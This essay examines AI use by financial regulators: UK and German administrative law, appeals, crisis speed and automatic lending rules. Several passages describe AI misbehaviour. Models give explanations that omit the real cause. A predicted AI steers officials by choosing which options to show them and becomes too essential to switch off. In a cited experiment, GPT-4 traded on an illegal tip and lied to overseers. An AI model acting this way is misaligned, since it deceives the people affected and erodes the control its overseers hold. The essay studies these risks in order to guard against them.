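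A language model can write reasons for a recommendation, but they may not be the ones that led to it. Researchers have found that when a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer, the model's explanation often leaves out the hint. If an AI agent at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommended refusing a start-up's application mainly because the start-up resembled firms that had failed, but wrote a notice about weak cash-flow forecasts, the start-up would spend its response correcting the forecasts. The officer who signs the notice can prevent this only by assessing the evidence themselves and giving their own reasons for the decision.

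The law also limits who may use a regulator's discretion, meaning its freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. UK legislation lets the FCA assign its functions to committees and staff. A decision to issue a warning notice must generally involve at least one person who was not directly involved in gathering the evidence, and an AI system cannot fill that role because it is not a person. English courts also object when an authority with discretion follows a policy so rigidly that it will not listen to anyone with something new to say. Officials who always followed an AI's score could make the same mistake, even if the score were usually right.

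An applicant refused by the FCA can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that may consider new evidence. If the tribunal finds fault with the refusal, it sends the case back to the FCA to reconsider. The FCA therefore needs staff who can reassess an application without relying on the AI tool that made the error.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that appeals work partly because officials can explain themselves. A court can ask a supervisor why they reached a decision and separately ask the authority what guidelines it gave them. With an AI system, the guidelines may be hard to separate from the decision. An authority can also retrain or dismiss a supervisor who makes mistakes, and other supervisors may not share that person's faults. If one AI system makes all the decisions, it may repeat a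 mistake in every similar case.

### Germany's section 35a

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate an individual decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room for the authority to judge for itself whether a vague legal term applies.

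Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, can in some circumstances demand that a bank dismiss a director instead of withdrawing the bank's licence. Because BaFin has a choice, it is not allowed to fully automate that decision. German legislators could, however, let a computer issue a bill whose amount is set by a table of fees. Even then, German law requires the authority to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automated process would miss. A similar rule would help loan applicants who have such facts to offer, but this one does not apply to banks' lending.

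Section 35a permits full automation mainly where ordinary software would be enough. An authority might most want AI for cases such as judging a director's conduct from thousands of pages, but it often has discretion in these cases.

Section 35a covers only decisions made entirely by a machine. BaFin could let an AI draft the demand for the director's dismissal, and the section does not specify how long the official must spend on it before signing. However, German courts can overturn a decision if the authority had discretion and failed to use it. BaFin could therefore lose the case if the official signed quickly and the director's lawyers could show that nobody had considered a milder measure. This gives BaFin a reason to keep evidence of what the official considered, much as UK banks need evidence of meaningful involvement.

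### Danielsson and Uthemann on "wishful thinking"

Even if the law requires an official to decide, the official may have little real choice. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada expect the leaders of financial authorities to conclude that AI should only advise and people should always decide. Danielsson and Uthemann write that this might be "wishful thinking".

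In Danielsson and Uthemann's argument, a financial authority asks an AI to look for weaknesses in the financial system and compare possible responses. The AI relies on its own model of the system, which its operators may not understand. It then gives officials one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, and they pick the sensible one. An AI that is trying to get the best result may even select the options to stop its operators from choosing badly. Danielsson and Uthemann note that human advisers do the same.

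The AI performs well on simple tasks, so the authority trusts it with harder ones. Eventually it performs essential functions, and switching it off seems too dangerous. At that point the AI makes the decisions in practice, regardless of the authority's rules.

Danielsson and Uthemann are making a prediction, and they give no example of this happening to an authority. They wrote that authorities were using AI mostly for routine forecasting and basic analysis, and the ECB's tools still mainly help people read and search. Some steps in their argument are more convincing than others.

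### How well the argument holds up

Officials can sometimes check an AI model's advice without understanding the model. If it flags a fund for borrowing too much, they can ask the fund for its accounts. Checking a prediction of how hundreds of banks will react to a rescue is much harder, because officials can try only one course of action and will never see the results of the others.

An AI can steer officials without having aims of its own, simply by leaving out an option. Suppose a bank is failing on a Friday night, and the AI offers a choice between selling it to a rival by Monday and letting it collapse. The officials choose the sale. They might have preferred to separate the bank's good assets from its bad ones, as Sweden did with failing banks in 1992, but the AI did not include that option. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the Swedish rescue as an example of the creative solutions that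 crises often require.

Officials can protect themselves by writing down their own options before they see the AI's, and by having analysts outside the team look for missing options. This takes time, so it suits a licence refusal better than an emergency decision. People also do not accept advice as readily as Danielsson and Uthemann assume. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment ignored much of what their AI recommended, and often did worse as a result. But they had no long record of good advice from the AI to make them trust it.

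Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities use several AI systems, trained on different data and bought from different suppliers. If the systems disagreed, officials would have to decide the question themselves. Suppose each of two systems misses 10% of serious threats. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both, but if they learned from the same data, nearly 10% could. The few suppliers of advanced AI may well use similar data. An authority should also avoid relying on the same system as the banks it supervises, because a system that recommends a bad practice to a bank may not flag it for the regulator.

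The most plausible step is that trust in the AI grows, because people can easily see it succeed at routine work. But that success is weak evidence of how it would perform in a crisis. A typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis about one year in 43, so there are few cases to learn from, and they differ in their details. Danielsson and Uthemann compare several kinds of task.

| Task | Data to learn from | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
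|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud, checking compliance and protecting consumers | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Dealing with a small bank's failure | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
| Dealing with a large bank's failure | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Managing a global crisis | Very rare or unavailable | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

An authority could require separate evidence for each use of AI, so that a record of checking 10,000 filings correctly would not count as evidence that the AI can advise on a failing bank. Licensing falls between these two uses, because the FCA has plenty of past applications to learn from but may take years to find out that it licensed the wrong firm.

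Authorities can also test whether they have become dependent on AI by running a drill in which two teams handle the same imaginary bank failure over a weekend, one with the AI and one without. If the team without the AI cannot finish, the authority knows which skills it has lost. If that team finds a good option missing from the AI's list, the authority has evidence that the list steers its decisions. Drills take staff time and are easy to postpone, so someone outside the team that runs the AI should set the dates.

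These precautions could probably keep an authority in control of decisions that take weeks, such as those on licences and fines, but they help much less when it has only minutes to decide.

### When markets move faster than officials

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to hold its risky assets or try to sell them before other banks do, because the first to sell gets the best price. AI systems can decide very quickly, and they may all make the same choice if they learned from similar data. They calm the market if they hold and speed up the crisis if they sell. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect small shocks to become milder and large ones worse, which could lead authorities to believe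 that AI had made markets safer.

How fast bank runs would be with AI agents is uncertain, but fast runs already happen without them. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and officials closed the bank the next morning.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that waiting for officials could make a crisis more likely, because a bank's AI will take their expected response into account. Suppose it estimates that the bank would lose £50 million by selling at once, £10 million by holding on if the central bank lends in time, and £200 million if the lending comes too late. Holding on has the lower expected loss only if the chance of timely lending is above about 79%. If a committee needs three hours to approve the lending and prices could collapse in forty minutes, the AI will sell. If the lending were automatic and the AI's estimates reflected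 that, it would hold on, and there might be no crisis.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose linking a regulator's AI directly to banks' AI systems so that it can query them about how they would respond to a hypothetical shock. The answers might show supervisors in advance how large a fall in prices would make all the systems sell at once, but they may be unreliable. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers told GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip and lied about it to its overseers. A regulator would need to compare the answers with how the systems traded in real shocks.

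### Rules agreed in advance

Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to consider committing to lend automatically when certain market indicators reach set levels. People would choose the indicators, amounts and conditions in calm times, and no one would have to approve the loans during a crisis. To protect the central bank, borrowers would pledge collateral worth more than the loan. For example, a bank might have to pledge £110 million of bonds to borrow £100 million. If the indicators triggered a loan by mistake, the bank would repay it and the central bank would probably lose little.

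Such a rule resembles the decisions that section 35a lets German authorities automate, because legislators could approve it in advance and the machine would have no discretion in applying it. People would still have the final say over the rule, but not over each loan.

Danielsson and Uthemann also think central banks will probably need an AI that chooses its own response. This fits poorly with their argument that AI is least reliable in a crisis, when data are scarce and objectives change. They also note that elected leaders take charge in the worst crises, because only they have the authority to move large sums from one group to another. A fixed rule for lending against good collateral is easier to defend, because it can work without an accurate diagnosis of the crisis.

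Fixed rules have their own weaknesses. Banks may take more risks if they know that help is automatic, and traders may try to push an indicator past the trigger. A rule can also cause the panic it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China began pausing share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. Many investors appear to have rushed to sell before the market closed. The rule shut the market twice in four days before officials suspended it. A similar US rule with wider limits paused trading on four days in March 2020 without forcing an early close.

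Automatic trading pauses may suit human control better than automatic loans, because they give officials time to decide. They would be less useful if AI systems were trading across many markets at once, since a pause in one market could push the selling into another.

A central bank could combine speed with human control by capping automatic lending. It might lend up to £20 billion without approval, enough for banks' AI systems to predict that help will arrive in time, and require officials to approve anything more. Officials should not be able to cancel the first £20 billion once lending is triggered, because banks that feared a cancellation would sell assets early. The cap must also be large enough to last until officials can meet, and the central bank can estimate how long that takes by holding an unannounced drill.
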